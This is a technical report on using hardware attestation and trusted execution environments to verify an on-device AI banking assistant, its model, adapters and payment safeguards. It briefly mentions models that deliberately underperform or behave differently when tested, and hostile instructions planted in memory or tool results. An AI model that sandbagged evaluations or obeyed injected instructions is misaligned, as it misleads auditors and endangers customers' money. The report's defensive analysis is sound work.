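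Chantasantitam and colleagues avoided most of the slowdown by combining an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU that has its own TEE. Evaluating the same Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73. The increase was about 11% when the test data stayed on disk, because the TEE had to measure each record while reading it.

AttestLLM also reports how much time attestation adds to ordinary use. A single prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15 because the TEE hashed all 15 gigabytes of weights for one answer. For 50 prompts in one session, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. The bank would therefore want the assistant to measure its model once per session and link each payment to that measurement.

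Auditors have begun to use this kind of arrangement. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026) described working with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels AI policy think tank, who was evaluating frontier model weights inside enclaves. The auditor supplies the test, the laboratory supplies the model, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

The signed score is only as trustworthy as the TEE that produced it. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, including memory interposers like the one used in TEE.fail. A maker that ran the tests on its own servers could therefore forge a good score for a model it had never tested. The bank should prefer tests on hardware the maker doesn't control.

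Compression may also change how safely a model behaves, so an audit of one version may not hold for another. Schnabl and colleagues use a TEE to certify that a small 4-bit model came from a particular larger one, so that an audit of the small model can stand in for an audit of the large one. In their tests, the 4-bit version in the enclave answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly and the 16-bit version on the GPU answered 58.9%, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The rates of toxic answers were 2.4% and 2.6%, a difference of one answer in 500, which is too small to show whether compression affects safety. The bank can avoid the question by requiring test results for the exact 4-bit file on the phone.

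### The same weights can behave differently

An attested score measures how the model did on one set of questions. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a fraudulent invoice unless the test included fraudulent invoices. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. If a model can detect when it is being tested, its score may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, even though the TEE calculated the score correctly.

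The assistant's behaviour also depends on things outside the weights, most obviously its fixed instructions. The same model can refuse a request under one set of instructions and carry it out under another. Bicakci's design for assessing grant applications measures the prompt template and the scoring rules along with the model, because an agency might deploy the wrong rules by mistake or on purpose.

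Adapters change a model more directly. A common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The phone can store these in a separate file, so the hash of the original weights stays the same while the model's answers change. AttestLLM's hypervisor is supposed to block unauthorised adapters, but some adapters are legitimate. In 2024, Google said in its documentation that app developers could supply a LoRA block to tune Gemini Nano for their own apps.

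An assistant may also remember earlier conversations. Chantasantitam and colleagues include a hash of the session's history in their evidence, which would let an auditor confirm later what the model had seen. But every owner's history is different, so no one can publish a reference value. To find out whether the history contained a hostile instruction, the bank would have to read its customer's private conversations.

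| Part of the assistant | Can its maker publish a reference hash? | What a matching hash leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | Yes | Behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover |
| Fixed instructions | Yes | How well the model follows them |
| Adapter | Yes, if the maker approves each one | How the model behaves with the adapter added |
| Memory of past conversations | No | Whether it contains a hostile instruction |
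| Tools | Yes for their code, no for what they return | Whether a web page or email misleads the model |

Even for the parts with reference hashes, the bank needs test results for the combination. Suppose it accepts three versions of the model, five adapters and ten versions of the instructions. It needs only 18 reference hashes, but they allow 150 different assistants, and a safe result for one doesn't show that the others are safe. The bank would do better to approve a few complete combinations that someone has tested on payment orders, and refuse the rest.

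## What a failed attestation shows: Android's 2026 change of root certificate

A bank that accepts only approved assistants will sometimes refuse a sound one, because attestations can fail for reasons unrelated to the model or its safety layer. In 2026, Google changed the root certificate behind Android's attestations. A bank that missed the change would have started rejecting most modern phones, even though nobody had tampered with them.

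### The new root certificate

Google's original root key for Android attestation uses RSA, an older signature method. Google (2022) told developers that an ECDSA key would eventually replace it. According to Android's guide, the new root began signing certificates on 1 February 2026, and phones with Remote Key Provisioning (RKP) were to use only the new root by 10 April. Phones with factory keys can't switch, so verifiers need both roots.

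RKP certificates last up to about two months, so phones probably moved to the new root one by one as their old certificates expired. A bank that hadn't updated its verifier would have seen failures rise over several weeks.

Suppose a customer registers a new phone with such a bank in May. The phone's statement is accurate, but the verifier doesn't recognise the root at the top of the chain and rejects the phone. Android's guide treats an unknown root as a lack of proof that secure hardware holds the key, not as proof of a compromised key.

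Adding the new certificate may not be enough. *Android Key Attestation Root Certificate Rotation (2026)*, from the app-security company Protectt.ai, warns that some verifiers can check only RSA signatures and others expect a chain of fixed length, while RKP chains can vary in length. Android's guide prints four versions of the old root's certificate, all for the same key, and the first expired on 24 May 2026. A verifier that held only that version and enforced its expiry date would then have rejected phones with factory keys as well.

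Protectt.ai recommends loading the roots from Google's web address, but Android warns developers not to fetch them while the verifier is running. Android's advice is safer for the bank, since anyone who could alter the download could add their own root and approve any phone. However, somebody then has to remember to update the roots. Google also plans a root key for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, so verifiers will need another update.

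Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* says verifiers without the new root now reject most modern Android phones. It lists device-management platforms and identity providers among the systems at risk, but neither it nor Protectt.ai names a service that locked people out. The rejections follow from how certificate chains work, but it is unclear how many people they affected.

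Some software seems to have added Google's new root late. NewReleases' *pypi webauthn 2.8.0* shows that a Python library for passwordless login added a new root for Android attestations around June 2026, but the release notes don't identify the root. If it was Google's, websites that relied on the library's built-in roots could have rejected recent phones for two months.

An outdated verifier would also have favoured the riskier phones. RKP phones have no factory key to leak, while the leaked factory keys that forgers use still chain to the old root. The bank could have turned away an honest customer with a new phone and accepted a forger whose leaked key Google had not yet revoked.

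If the bank asked for an attestation before every payment, the mistake would have stopped payments from every RKP phone. Customers who had already registered would have noticed nothing if the bank asked only at registration.

### Sound devices that failed

In July 2026, healthy Windows PCs began to fail checks in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's devices. Patch My PC, which sells software for managing updates, describes PCs that showed errors for disk encryption, Secure Boot (the PC's check on its startup software) and code integrity, although all three were turned on. The only fault was that Windows had failed to obtain the signed attestation result that all three checks depend on.

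Microsoft traced the problem to a coding error in Windows builds from 14 July. It affected PCs that had the update before they finished enrolling in Intune. Patch My PC found that the update had switched on a new way of preparing the TPM's identity. Switching this off on an affected PC restored attestation without any repair to the TPM. Some PCs had also lost attestation because an upgrade to a new kind of certificate failed, even though their old certificate still worked. Microsoft's correction makes Windows keep the old certificate if the server reports that the new kind is unavailable.

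Phones have had similar problems. *Seeing spike in HARDWARE_BACKED_EVALUATION_FAILED for Android 16 devices* (Prathik, 2025), a post on a Google forum for businesses that manage Android devices, describes a sharp rise in failures from 4 August, mostly on Pixel phones, including about 500 Pixel 6 Pros. Some phones recovered without any change by their users. Two weeks later, a community manager said a ticket on the problem was closed but didn't give the cause.

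Many apps use Google's Play Integrity service instead of checking certificate chains themselves. Google's servers act as the verifier, examining a phone's evidence and returning a signed verdict, so a fault at Google can affect many apps at once. Google's status page lists an incident that began on 23 June 2026 and lasted 15 days, with errors and delays for affected users. Another entry, from October 2024, describes a 20-day Android security incident that caused some devices to fail integrity checks. The page doesn't give the number of devices that failed, and any one phone may have failed checks for only part of the 20 days.

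A service's attestation check can also break its own app. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in March the social network X introduced a check that stopped people from posting through third-party apps. The check also broke the official X Lite app, apparently by accident. X withdrew the requirement after complaints and restored it days later.

Sometimes an unchanged phone fails because the standard has changed. According to Bennett (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, Google tightened the requirements for Play Integrity's "strong" verdict in May 2025. Phones with Android 13 or later now need hardware-backed evidence and a security patch from the past 12 months. A phone last patched in March 2024 could have passed in April 2025 and failed in June. This failure is useful to the bank because the phone may have flaws that newer patches fix, but it is not evidence that anyone has exploited them.

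### GrapheneOS

GrapheneOS is an alternative version of Android that runs on Google's Pixel phones. Its developers sign it with their own keys, and its users can lock the bootloader after installing it. The phone then reports the yellow boot state, which the attestation format calls SelfSigned.

The bank could still identify the system. GrapheneOS publishes a signed list of its boot keys for 21 Pixel models. The verifier would follow the certificate chain to Google's root as usual, accept the SelfSigned state, and compare the verifiedBootKey field with the list. A match would establish claim A and a version of claim B, namely that the phone started the system GrapheneOS signed instead of the one Google signed.

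Apps that require Play Integrity's stricter verdicts reject these phones anyway. According to Android Authority, Google considers a device genuine only if it has a certified build of Android, which excludes nearly every alternative system. Phones with unlocked bootloaders also fail the stricter checks, so their owners can't use many banking, medical and gaming apps. An app that checks only the verdict therefore treats a phone with a locked bootloader and an identifiable system the same as a phone that could be running any software.

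GrapheneOS argues that the exclusion has no security justification, and that apps are enforcing Google's business interests because GrapheneOS doesn't license Google's services. It also says some low-quality phones shipped with broken hardware attestation and still pass Play Integrity. GrapheneOS is a party to this dispute, but its technical point is sound, since Android's attestation format does let a verifier approve other operating systems.

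Its claim that no security reason exists is too strong. If the bank accepts GrapheneOS, it has to trust another organisation to protect its signing keys and release safe updates. It also has to add a boot key for each new model and test the assistant on a second system. A bank could reasonably decline to take on these requirements, but they don't show that a GrapheneOS phone is less secure.

GrapheneOS suggests that apps could accommodate phones with broken hardware attestation by accepting either a hardware attestation or a Play Integrity verdict. That would reduce wrongful refusals, but an attacker would need to defeat only the weaker check.

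### What each cause says about the three claims

| Cause of the failure | A: key in genuine hardware | B: boot chain and system unmodified | C: declared model and safety software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated verifier | No evidence against it | No evidence against it | No evidence |
| Revoked shared key | Unproven, though most phones in the batch are genuine | Unproven, since a forger can write any boot state | No evidence |
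| Other operating system | Can still hold | Not the manufacturer's system, but the boot key may identify it | No evidence |
| Old patch level | Can still hold | Approved software, possibly with known flaws | No direct evidence |
| Missing hardware | No proof | No hardware-backed proof | No evidence |
| Network fault | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Unlocked bootloader | Can still hold | No protected boot chain | Unsupported, since the owner can change any software |
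| Altered model | Can still hold | Can still hold | False, if the attestation measures the model |

Only an altered model directly contradicts claim C, and Android's attestation can't fail for that reason, since it doesn't measure the model.

An attacker can imitate some of the harmless causes of failure. They can disconnect a modified phone from the network and claim a fault, or present a certificate chain that ends in a root they made themselves. An outdated verifier reports both that forged root and Google's new one as unknown. The bank can tell them apart by comparing the root's public key with the ones Google has published.

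### How much a failure changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how far a failed attestation should raise the bank's suspicion that someone has altered the model:

P(altered | fail) = P(fail | altered) × P(altered) / P(fail)

Suppose the bank has some measurement of the model, and assume the following invented figures:

- 0.1% of phones have an altered model.
- 90% of those phones fail attestation.
- 2% of the other phones fail too.

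Among a million phones, 1,000 have an altered model, and 900 of those fail. Of the other 999,000, 19,980 fail. So 900 of the 20,880 failing phones, or 4.3%, have an altered model. That is 43 times the starting rate of 0.1%, but about 96% of failing phones still have the approved model. Among the 979,120 phones that pass, 100 have an altered model, so a pass lowers the probability from 0.1% to 0.01%.

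The result depends on how much more often altered phones fail attestation than unaltered ones. The table keeps the starting figure at 0.1% and varies the failure rates.

| Situation | Altered phones that fail | Other phones that fail | Probability of alteration after a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions above | 90% | 2% | 4.3% | 0.01% |
| Outdated verifier also rejects 60% of phones, altered or not | 96% | 60.8% | 0.16% | 0.01% |
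| Most attackers use leaked keys or helper phones | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Outdated verifier, and most attackers use leaked factory keys | 10% | 60.8% | 0.02% | 0.23% |
| Nothing measures the model, but half of those who alter it unlock the bootloader | 51% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Nothing measures the model, and altering it changes nothing that the phone measures | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the outdated verifier, a failure means very little because so many sound phones fail. A pass is as informative as before, since the phones that still pass have met all the same conditions. But if attackers also use leaked factory keys that chain to the old root, a phone that passes is more likely to have an altered model than one that fails.

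In the last row, the two failure rates are equal, so neither result is evidence about the model. The bank is in this situation if it relies on Android's attestation alone and the owner can change the model without disturbing the boot chain. If the owner has to unlock the bootloader first, the bank gets some indirect evidence, because the attestation will show that the bootloader is unlocked.

The 90% figure is the hardest to estimate. A careless owner's phone will often fail attestation, but a skilled attacker will test an altered phone and use it only once it passes, so the attackers who can do the most damage may be the least likely to fail.

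### Retrying and finding the cause

A second attempt can separate temporary faults from lasting ones. Suppose three quarters of the sound phones that fail recover within a day, while those with an altered model keep failing. Then 0.5% of sound phones still fail, and the chance that a failing phone has an altered model rises from 4.3% to 15%. Retrying doesn't help when a harmless fault, such as an outdated verifier, lasts for weeks.

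The bank can also check which step failed, because Google's verification library returns different results for different problems. If the chain ends in Google's new root, the bank should update its list of roots and try again. If the patch level is too old, it can ask the customer to install an update. If the bootloader is unlocked, trying again won't change the result.

Patterns across customers are often more informative than any one failure. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 60% over ten weeks, a fault at the verifier is a much more likely explanation than many customers suddenly altering models. A rise confined to one phone model after an update suggests a fault in that update. In Prathik's case, the date and the phones involved already pointed to a common cause.

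The bank still needs to limit what a phone can do during the diagnosis. If it restored full permissions whenever a failure looked like a network fault, attackers would have a reason to cause or fake such a fault. A missing attestation should therefore lead to the same temporary limits as a failed one.

### Who can restrict a compromised device

The assistant's app could switch off payments when it receives a failed attestation result. This works on an uncompromised phone with a temporary problem, but on a compromised phone, whoever controls the software can remove that instruction or change the result. Asking the owner to confirm payments on the phone's screen has the same weakness, because compromised software controls what the screen shows and can confirm the payment itself.

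The bank therefore has to enforce the restriction on its own servers, by rejecting payment orders signed with that phone's key. A mail provider can stop sending new messages, and the operator of the larger cloud model can refuse requests from the phone. But none of them can withdraw what the phone already has. A thief can still read mail stored unencrypted, and an owner can still use the 8-billion-parameter model without its guard. Secure hardware could withhold the keys to encrypted data, but only if the attacker has not compromised it too.

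The bank can give partial access to a phone that fails attestation. Samsung Knox (2025) describes an attestation feature for Intune that lets administrators choose what happens to Samsung phones that don't comply. The bank could still let the customer see the account balance on a failing phone, but require confirmation through a separate card reader for any payment. Allowing payments up to €20 without confirmation would be more convenient but less secure.

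### Wrongful lockouts and missed tampering

In the earlier example of a leaked key, an honest failure cost €15 and a fraudulent payment cost €200. The table applies these invented figures to the 20,880 failing phones in the first calculation. It assumes that each altered phone makes one fraudulent payment up to the limit, and that a fifth of the honest customers still call the helpline when the limit is €20.

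| Response to a failure | Cost of honest failures | Fraud losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all payments | €299,700 | €0 | €299,700 |
| Ignore the failure | €0 | €180,000 | €180,000 |
| Lower the limit to €20 | €59,940 | €18,000 | €77,940 |

The lower limit costs least because it prevents most of the loss without sending every honest customer to the helpline. The ranking of refusing and ignoring changes more easily. With two fraudulent payments per altered phone, ignoring failures would cost €360,000, more than refusing. The bank should therefore apply the €20 limit to a day's total, so that an attacker can't get around it by sending more orders.

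The table's figures also hold only if attackers don't respond to the bank's policy. If failing attestation had no consequences, an owner who wanted to remove the guard model would no longer need a leaked key or a second phone. More owners would probably alter their phones, and the €180,000 would be an underestimate. A known and lasting consequence for failing is therefore worth something, even if it seems too expensive when the bank counts only current losses.

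Refusing customers costs much more during a large fault. With the outdated verifier in the second row of the Bayes table, about 607,000 honest customers would fail attestation. Refusing them all would cost €9.1 million, while ignoring the failures for one payment would cost €192,000 in fraud. The bank would do better to lower everyone's limit for a few days while it updated the verifier.

### What Android apps do in practice

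Most Android apps have no such policy, because they don't use Google's attestation services. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 apps, collected in April 2025, for Play Integrity and its predecessor, SafetyNet. About 90% contained neither. Of the 12,847 apps with "bank" in their package names, 11,521 contained neither, and only 321, or 2.5%, contained Play Integrity.

Another 1,005 of these banking apps contained only SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the apps either never used SafetyNet to protect their main functions or were built to keep working when it failed. Either way, the shutdown apparently made little difference to their users. An app that keeps working after a failed check avoids wrongly locking out customers, but it gives an attacker who can make the check fail the same access as an honest customer.

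When an app uses Play Integrity, its developer may not have decided how it should respond to a failed check. MacDonald and Herwig found calls to Play Integrity in 6,281 apps. In 1,721 of them, the calls came only from components written by other companies, such as Google's login software. In 142, they came only from the developer's own code, and in the rest they came from both. The outside components often protect their makers' own servers, so a failed check might block a login without the result reaching the system that approves payments.

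Banking apps without Play Integrity don't seem to make up for it with other protections. About 52% of them contained code to check whether the phone's owner had gained full control of the operating system, compared with 86% of banking apps with Play Integrity. This code runs on the phone itself, so someone who has altered the phone can try to remove it or hide the signs it looks for.

MacDonald and Herwig searched app files for telltale text, which can't show whether an app requests a verdict while running or how a bank's server responds to one. They also counted every app equally, regardless of how many customers it had. They would not have counted an app as using attestation if it verified Android's key attestation directly, as the bank in the example does, though *KeyDroid* suggests that such apps are rare too.

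## Using more than one root of trust

A bank that finds one root of trust too easy to forge, or too likely to fail on uncompromised phones, may ask for evidence from a second. How much this helps depends on how the bank combines the results and on whether a single event can defeat both roots.

### Acceptance rules

Suppose an attacker can forge the evidence from any one root with a probability of 5%, each root fails on a sound phone 2% of the time, and all these events are independent. The figures are invented. If the bank accepts a phone when at least k of n roots pass, the chance that it accepts a forgery is

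P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

The last column of the table uses the costs from the earlier examples, €200 for a fraudulent payment and €15 for an honest customer who fails. It assumes a million phones, of which 1,000 belong to attackers who each try once.

| The bank requires | Chance of accepting a forgery | Chance of refusing a sound phone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One root | 5% | 2% | €309,700 |
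| Either of two | 9.75% | 0.04% | €25,500 |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 3.96% | €593,900 |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.12% | €19,200 |
| All three | 0.01% | 5.88% | €881,300 |

With two roots, the bank can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If it accepts either root, an attacker needs to forge only one, so the chance of success nearly doubles. If it requires both, a sound phone has two chances to be wrongly rejected. Requiring two of three roots makes both errors less likely than relying on a single root, but the bank then has to find and maintain three roots, and the table doesn't account for that work.

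Accepting either of two roots of trust is cheap here because honest customers outnumber attackers 999 to 1 and each forgery costs little. Requiring both is cheaper only if a forgery costs more than about €6,200.

### When two roots fail together

The table depends heavily on independence. Suppose a fifth of all forgeries have a common cause, meaning an event that defeats every root at once. If β is that share and p is the 5% chance of forging one root, the chance of forging both is about

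βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.2 × 5% + (0.8 × 5%)² = 1.16%

This is more than four times the 0.25% in the table. The common cause accounts for 1 percentage point of it, and adding more roots doesn't reduce that part.

| Share of forgeries with a common cause | Both of two | All three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

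At 20%, a third root improves the result by only 0.15 percentage points. The bank would gain more by replacing one of its two roots with one that has less in common with the other.

The cases so far suggest several common causes:

- **Chip maker:** Intel's SGX and TDX attestations depend on the same provisioning key, so one theft defeats both.
- **Firmware:** a phone's TEE and secure element both learn from the bootloader how the phone started.
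- **Verifier:** if one server checks both attestations, a bug that makes it skip a signature check affects both.
- **Update key:** anyone who steals a manufacturer's signing key can send altered software to every component that accepts its updates.
- **Attack method:** different companies can make the same design choice. Chuang and colleagues used one kind of interposer against Intel and AMD, and say that their results affect nearly all server TEEs on the market at the time.

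Harmless failures can have common causes too. A verifier with an outdated list of root certificates may reject both attestations from a sound phone. If a fifth of harmless failures affect both roots, a bank that accepts either attestation will refuse 0.43% of sound phones, about ten times the 0.04% it would refuse if the failures were independent.

### Signal's three enclaves

The messaging service Signal has made one of the most thorough attempts to avoid common causes of failure. Signal can't read its users' messages, so a user who loses their phone also loses the keys to their account data. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), which lets users recover such a key with a short PIN.

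A short PIN is easy to guess, so something has to limit the number of attempts. SVR3 does this with three groups of TEEs from different makers, each in a different company's data centres: Intel SGX at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP at Google, and Nitro at Amazon.

1. The user's phone checks an attestation from each of the three.
2. The phone divides the secret so that nobody can rebuild it without all three parts. The simplest way to do this is to pick two random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and compute a third part, s ⊕ r₁ ⊕ r₂, where s is the secret. Any two parts look random. Signal's protocol is more elaborate because it also involves the PIN.
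3. To recover the secret, the user enters the PIN and the phone contacts all three groups. The servers never learn whether the PIN was correct.
4. After a fixed number of attempts, the servers delete their parts.

An attacker who has broken two of the three groups still can't rebuild the secret. If n is the number of groups, t the number that an attacker may break without defeating the system, and u the number of attempts each group allows, the attacker gets at most

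⌊nu / (t + 1)⌋

guesses, where the brackets mean rounding down. With n = 3 and t = 2, this equals u. If Signal had let any two groups recover the secret (t = 1), an attacker could have spread guesses across different pairs and made 1.5 times as many. For a random four-digit PIN and ten attempts per group, the chance of guessing correctly would rise from 0.1% to 0.15%.

The stricter threshold makes recovery less reliable, because all three groups must be working. Connell and colleagues say that Signal puts secrecy ahead of availability here. The harm from an outage is limited because the user's phone keeps a copy of the secret and can make a new backup elsewhere. Only people who lose their phones between the failure and the new backup would lose the secret.

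The design cost $0.0025 per user per year, or $250,000 a year for 100 million users. In tests, storing a key took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering one took almost as long. Checking attestations took about 30% of that time.

TEE.fail worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP, so the three groups' chips are less independent than you might expect from their different makers. The separate data centres help more, because an attacker with an interposer would need access to servers at both Microsoft and Google, and would still have to break into Amazon's system. But Signal writes the software for all three groups and the app that divides the secret, so a malicious or faulty app could expose the secret before dividing it. Signal publishes the app's code so that outsiders can look for such problems.

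Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker won't break all three groups in the time it takes to notice a flaw and replace the affected servers. Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers (2026), in *Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit*, criticise backup designs that implicitly rely on TEE makers' certificate systems, because the theft of a few keys would be catastrophic. They propose replacing backup servers regularly and giving each new one independent keys.

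Signal may no longer use SVR3, the three-way design. In mid-2024 it had rolled out an initial version to millions of people and was still deploying the rest. In January 2025, Signal removed a "deprecated" field for SVR3 credentials from its server code, and in July 2025 it added a component for another service, SVR-B. *SVRAuthCredentialStorage.swift* (2023), a file in Signal's iPhone app, stores credentials for SVR2, the predecessor that relies on a single group. This evidence suggests that SVR3 was withdrawn or never fully adopted, but it doesn't prove either or show why.

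Signal's newer message backups rely less on a PIN. *Introducing Signal Secure Backups* (jimio, 2025) describes a 64-character recovery key that the user's device generates and never shares with Signal's servers. Nobody can realistically guess such a key, so no server has to count attempts. But the user has to keep it safe, and Signal can't help anyone who loses it.

The bank's assistant could use a similar split for a payment key, which is short and random. It could not split an email this way, because the model needs the whole readable text to answer a question about it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that adding operators protects integrity but harms confidentiality. If several operators run the same task, one honest operator can expose a wrong result, but any operator that receives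 the full data can leak it. If each of three operators independently had a 5% chance of leaking an email, sending it to all three would raise the chance of a leak to about 14%.

### Proof of Cloud

TEE.fail needs physical access to a server, so a customer would want to know whose building the server is in, but ordinary TEE attestation doesn't show this. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the startup firmware for its protected virtual machines. Anyone could run the same firmware on an Intel machine in a basement, and its attestation would look exactly like one from Google's data centre.

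*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second root of trust that belongs to the data centre's owner. The chip maker's root attests to the processor and the software it measured, while the owner's root, for example a TPM in the server, ties that software to a known site. *Mind the Gap*, from the Ethereum infrastructure company Flashbots, presents the same design as a way to make attestation cover physical attacks and attackers who control privileged software.

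An alliance also called Proof of Cloud is building a registry of servers. A member, zkVerify (2025), says the registry links each processor's hardware identifier to a verified facility, and that several members check and sign every entry. A forger who extracted a key from a server at home would fail because nobody had registered that server.

According to the Ritual engineer, the alliance has planned three levels for the registry, and only the lowest is in operation. At this level, for each processor, people have to witness that a particular provider controls the hardware, which doesn't scale well. The next level would use the TPM design, and the highest would monitor servers continuously. zkVerify calls the registry public, but the engineer found no way for outsiders to query it.

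Even a complete registry would have limits. zkVerify says an attacker would have to break both the hardware and the physical location, but an employee who extracted a key from a registered server would do both in one break-in, and could then use the key on any machine elsewhere. Somebody could also move a server the day after a witness sees it.

Intel has proposed another version of this idea, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If the operator resets the processor's identity after a suspected theft, the old statement becomes invalid, along with any forgeries that rely on it. The engineer reports that Intel has published the specification but not the tools, and that AMD has announced no equivalent. Google's position may have improved, since *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks’* announces a way to check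 whether Google Cloud hosts a server.

A commenter on the engineer's post asked whether this amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and to a large extent it does. The engineer replied that these companies keep their servers away from outside attackers, a protection that chip attestation lacks, but conceded that a government could compel a cloud company to cooperate. That is another possible common cause of failure in Signal's design, because all three of its cloud providers are American.

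For the phone assistant, proof of location would help most when a small company runs the larger model on rented servers. It would show that the company hadn't moved the model to a machine it could tamper with. It would help less against the data centre's owner, who has physical access to every machine in the registry.

### Binding two attestations

Two valid attestations count as two pieces of evidence about one device only if something links them. TEE.fail exploited the lack of such a link by borrowing a GPU's attestation from another computer.

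A protocol can connect the statements cryptographically. Suppose a server has a TEE and a TPM, and the verifier sends one challenge:

a₁ = Sign(TEE key; challenge, H(TPM public key), measurements)

a₂ = Sign(TPM key; challenge, H(a₁))

The TEE's statement names the TPM, and the TPM signs a hash of the TEE's statement. An attacker therefore can't combine an old a₁ with a new a₂, or replace one without invalidating the other. Sokolov notes that including outside data in a signed statement is a standard technique, and that Intel's SGX has a field for it.

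This shows that both keys took part in the same exchange, but not that they are in the same machine. An attacker who has forged the TEE's key can write the name of any TPM into a₁, then send a hash of a₁ to a genuine TPM in another building, which will sign it. The verifier therefore also needs a record of which TEE and TPM belong together. The factory could make this record when it assembles the machine, or the data centre's owner could make it on installation.

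Without such a record, requiring both roots adds little protection. An attacker who can always borrow a genuine attestation for one root has to forge only the other, so the chance of success rises from 0.25% back to 5%.

The same problem arises on phones. Suppose the bank wants one attestation from the TEE and one from the secure element. An owner with a leaked factory key can forge the TEE's attestation for a modified phone and get a real one from the secure element in an old, unmodified phone. The phone maker could prevent this by certifying the two components' keys together. But a permanent joint certificate would let services recognise the phone, so the maker would have to issue short-lived ones through something like Remote Key Provisioning. Even a joint certificate wouldn't stop a relay in which the old phone supplies both attestations.

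### Pinned keys

Another way to use extra evidence is to compare a phone with its own past. The bank normally accepts a statement from any phone whose certificates chain to Google's root. With pinning, it stores a key at the first meeting and afterwards accepts only statements connected to that key. GrapheneOS recommends this because security then depends on "the device's own hardware keystore rather than the overall ecosystem". Its Auditor app does it as follows, with the bank in place of the app's verifier:

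1. At registration, the bank checks the phone's certificate chain in the usual way.
2. The phone's secure hardware creates an extra key that can sign later attestations, and the bank stores the public half.
3. For each later check, the bank sends a new challenge. The phone returns a fresh statement about its boot state and patch level, signed with the stored key.

A factory key leaked from another phone a year later won't help an attacker pose as this customer's phone. The attacker would have to steal the pinned key from that phone, which was possible on the Samsung phones Shakevsky and colleagues studied. The bank can also compare each statement with the last. A patch level that moves backwards, for example, suggests somebody has installed older software.

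The bank can't use pinning to check whether the original registration was trustworthy. If the owner registered with a leaked key, or a reseller had already modified the phone, the bank stores the attacker's key and recognises it at every later check. Those checks confirm that the phone is the same one as before, even if it was never sound. If the owner registers the old phone from the drawer, the bank pins that too.

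The bank can therefore take more care at registration. It could ask the customer to register at a branch, accept only phones with Remote Key Provisioning, or keep the assistant's limit at €20 for the first month. A month also gives Google time to revoke a key that had leaked before registration, but this helps only if the bank checks the key's revocation status again.

Each new phone needs a first meeting, so if the bank has a million customers who replace their phones every three years, it will handle about 900 new pairings a day. An attacker who can't defeat a pinned key may call the helpline and claim to have lost the phone. The bank should make replacing a pinned key at least as hard as registering the first one, and should notify the customer of the replacement through another channel.

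Pinning needs no extra hardware because it uses what is already in the phone. It also preserves some privacy if each app has its own key. But it isn't an independent root, because a boot ROM flaw that lets the phone misreport its state affects pinned and ordinary statements equally.

### What a phone can use in practice

A phone's owner has fewer options than a cloud company, which can buy servers from several makers.

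| Second root | What it adds to the TEE | What the two still share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element in the phone | Keeps its keys safe if an attacker breaks the main processor | The bootloader's report, the phone maker's updates, usually Google's root | Slower, and not available on every phone |
| Paired device, such as a card reader | Its own processor, keys and screen | Possibly the maker or the update system | The owner has to carry it |
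| Remote service | Holds part of a payment key out of the owner's reach | Requests come from the same phone | Payments stop during an outage, and another company sees their timing |

The secure element strengthens claim A but contributes little to claim B. A separate card reader is more independent, particularly if the bank chooses the maker, but it can't check what software the phone runs. None of the three measures the model or the guard model, so none adds direct evidence for claim C.

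The acceptance rule also determines how much power vendors have. If the bank requires evidence from both Google and a secure element's maker, either company can lock out a customer by mistake or by policy. If the bank accepts either, customers can keep paying during one company's outage. GrapheneOS says that an app that verifies hardware attestations itself, instead of relying on Google's Play Integrity service, needs only the revocation list from Google and keeps working if the service goes down.

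Each added root also brings certificates to renew, revocation lists to check and reference values to update. The bank might have missed Google's 2026 change of root certificate even with only one root to maintain, and maintaining three gives it more chances to make such a mistake.

### Safeguards that need no attestation

The bank can limit what a compromised assistant does without knowing whether it is compromised. The most direct way is to enforce a limit on the bank's own servers. Suppose each attacker takes the maximum the bank allows in a day, and the chance of forgery is 5%, as above.

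| Protection | Chance of a successful forgery | Daily limit | Expected loss per attacker per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One root | 5% | €200 | €10.00 |
| Both of two roots, a fifth of forgeries with a common cause | 1.16% | €200 | €2.32 |
| One root and a lower limit | 5% | €20 | €1.00 |

The lower limit gives more protection than the second root, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of how independent two pieces of hardware are. It also caps the loss from prompt injection at €20. A second root doesn't reduce that loss, because the assistant still passes every attestation.

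Narrow permissions can make a low limit less inconvenient for an owner who wants the assistant to pay a €150 electricity bill. The bank could let the assistant pay up to €200 to companies that the owner has already approved, and nothing to anyone else. The bank would then refuse to pay an invented invoice with a new account number, however convincing it was. The mail provider could give the assistant access to one folder, without permission to send or delete messages. The bank and the mail provider have to enforce these permissions on their own servers, not on the phone.

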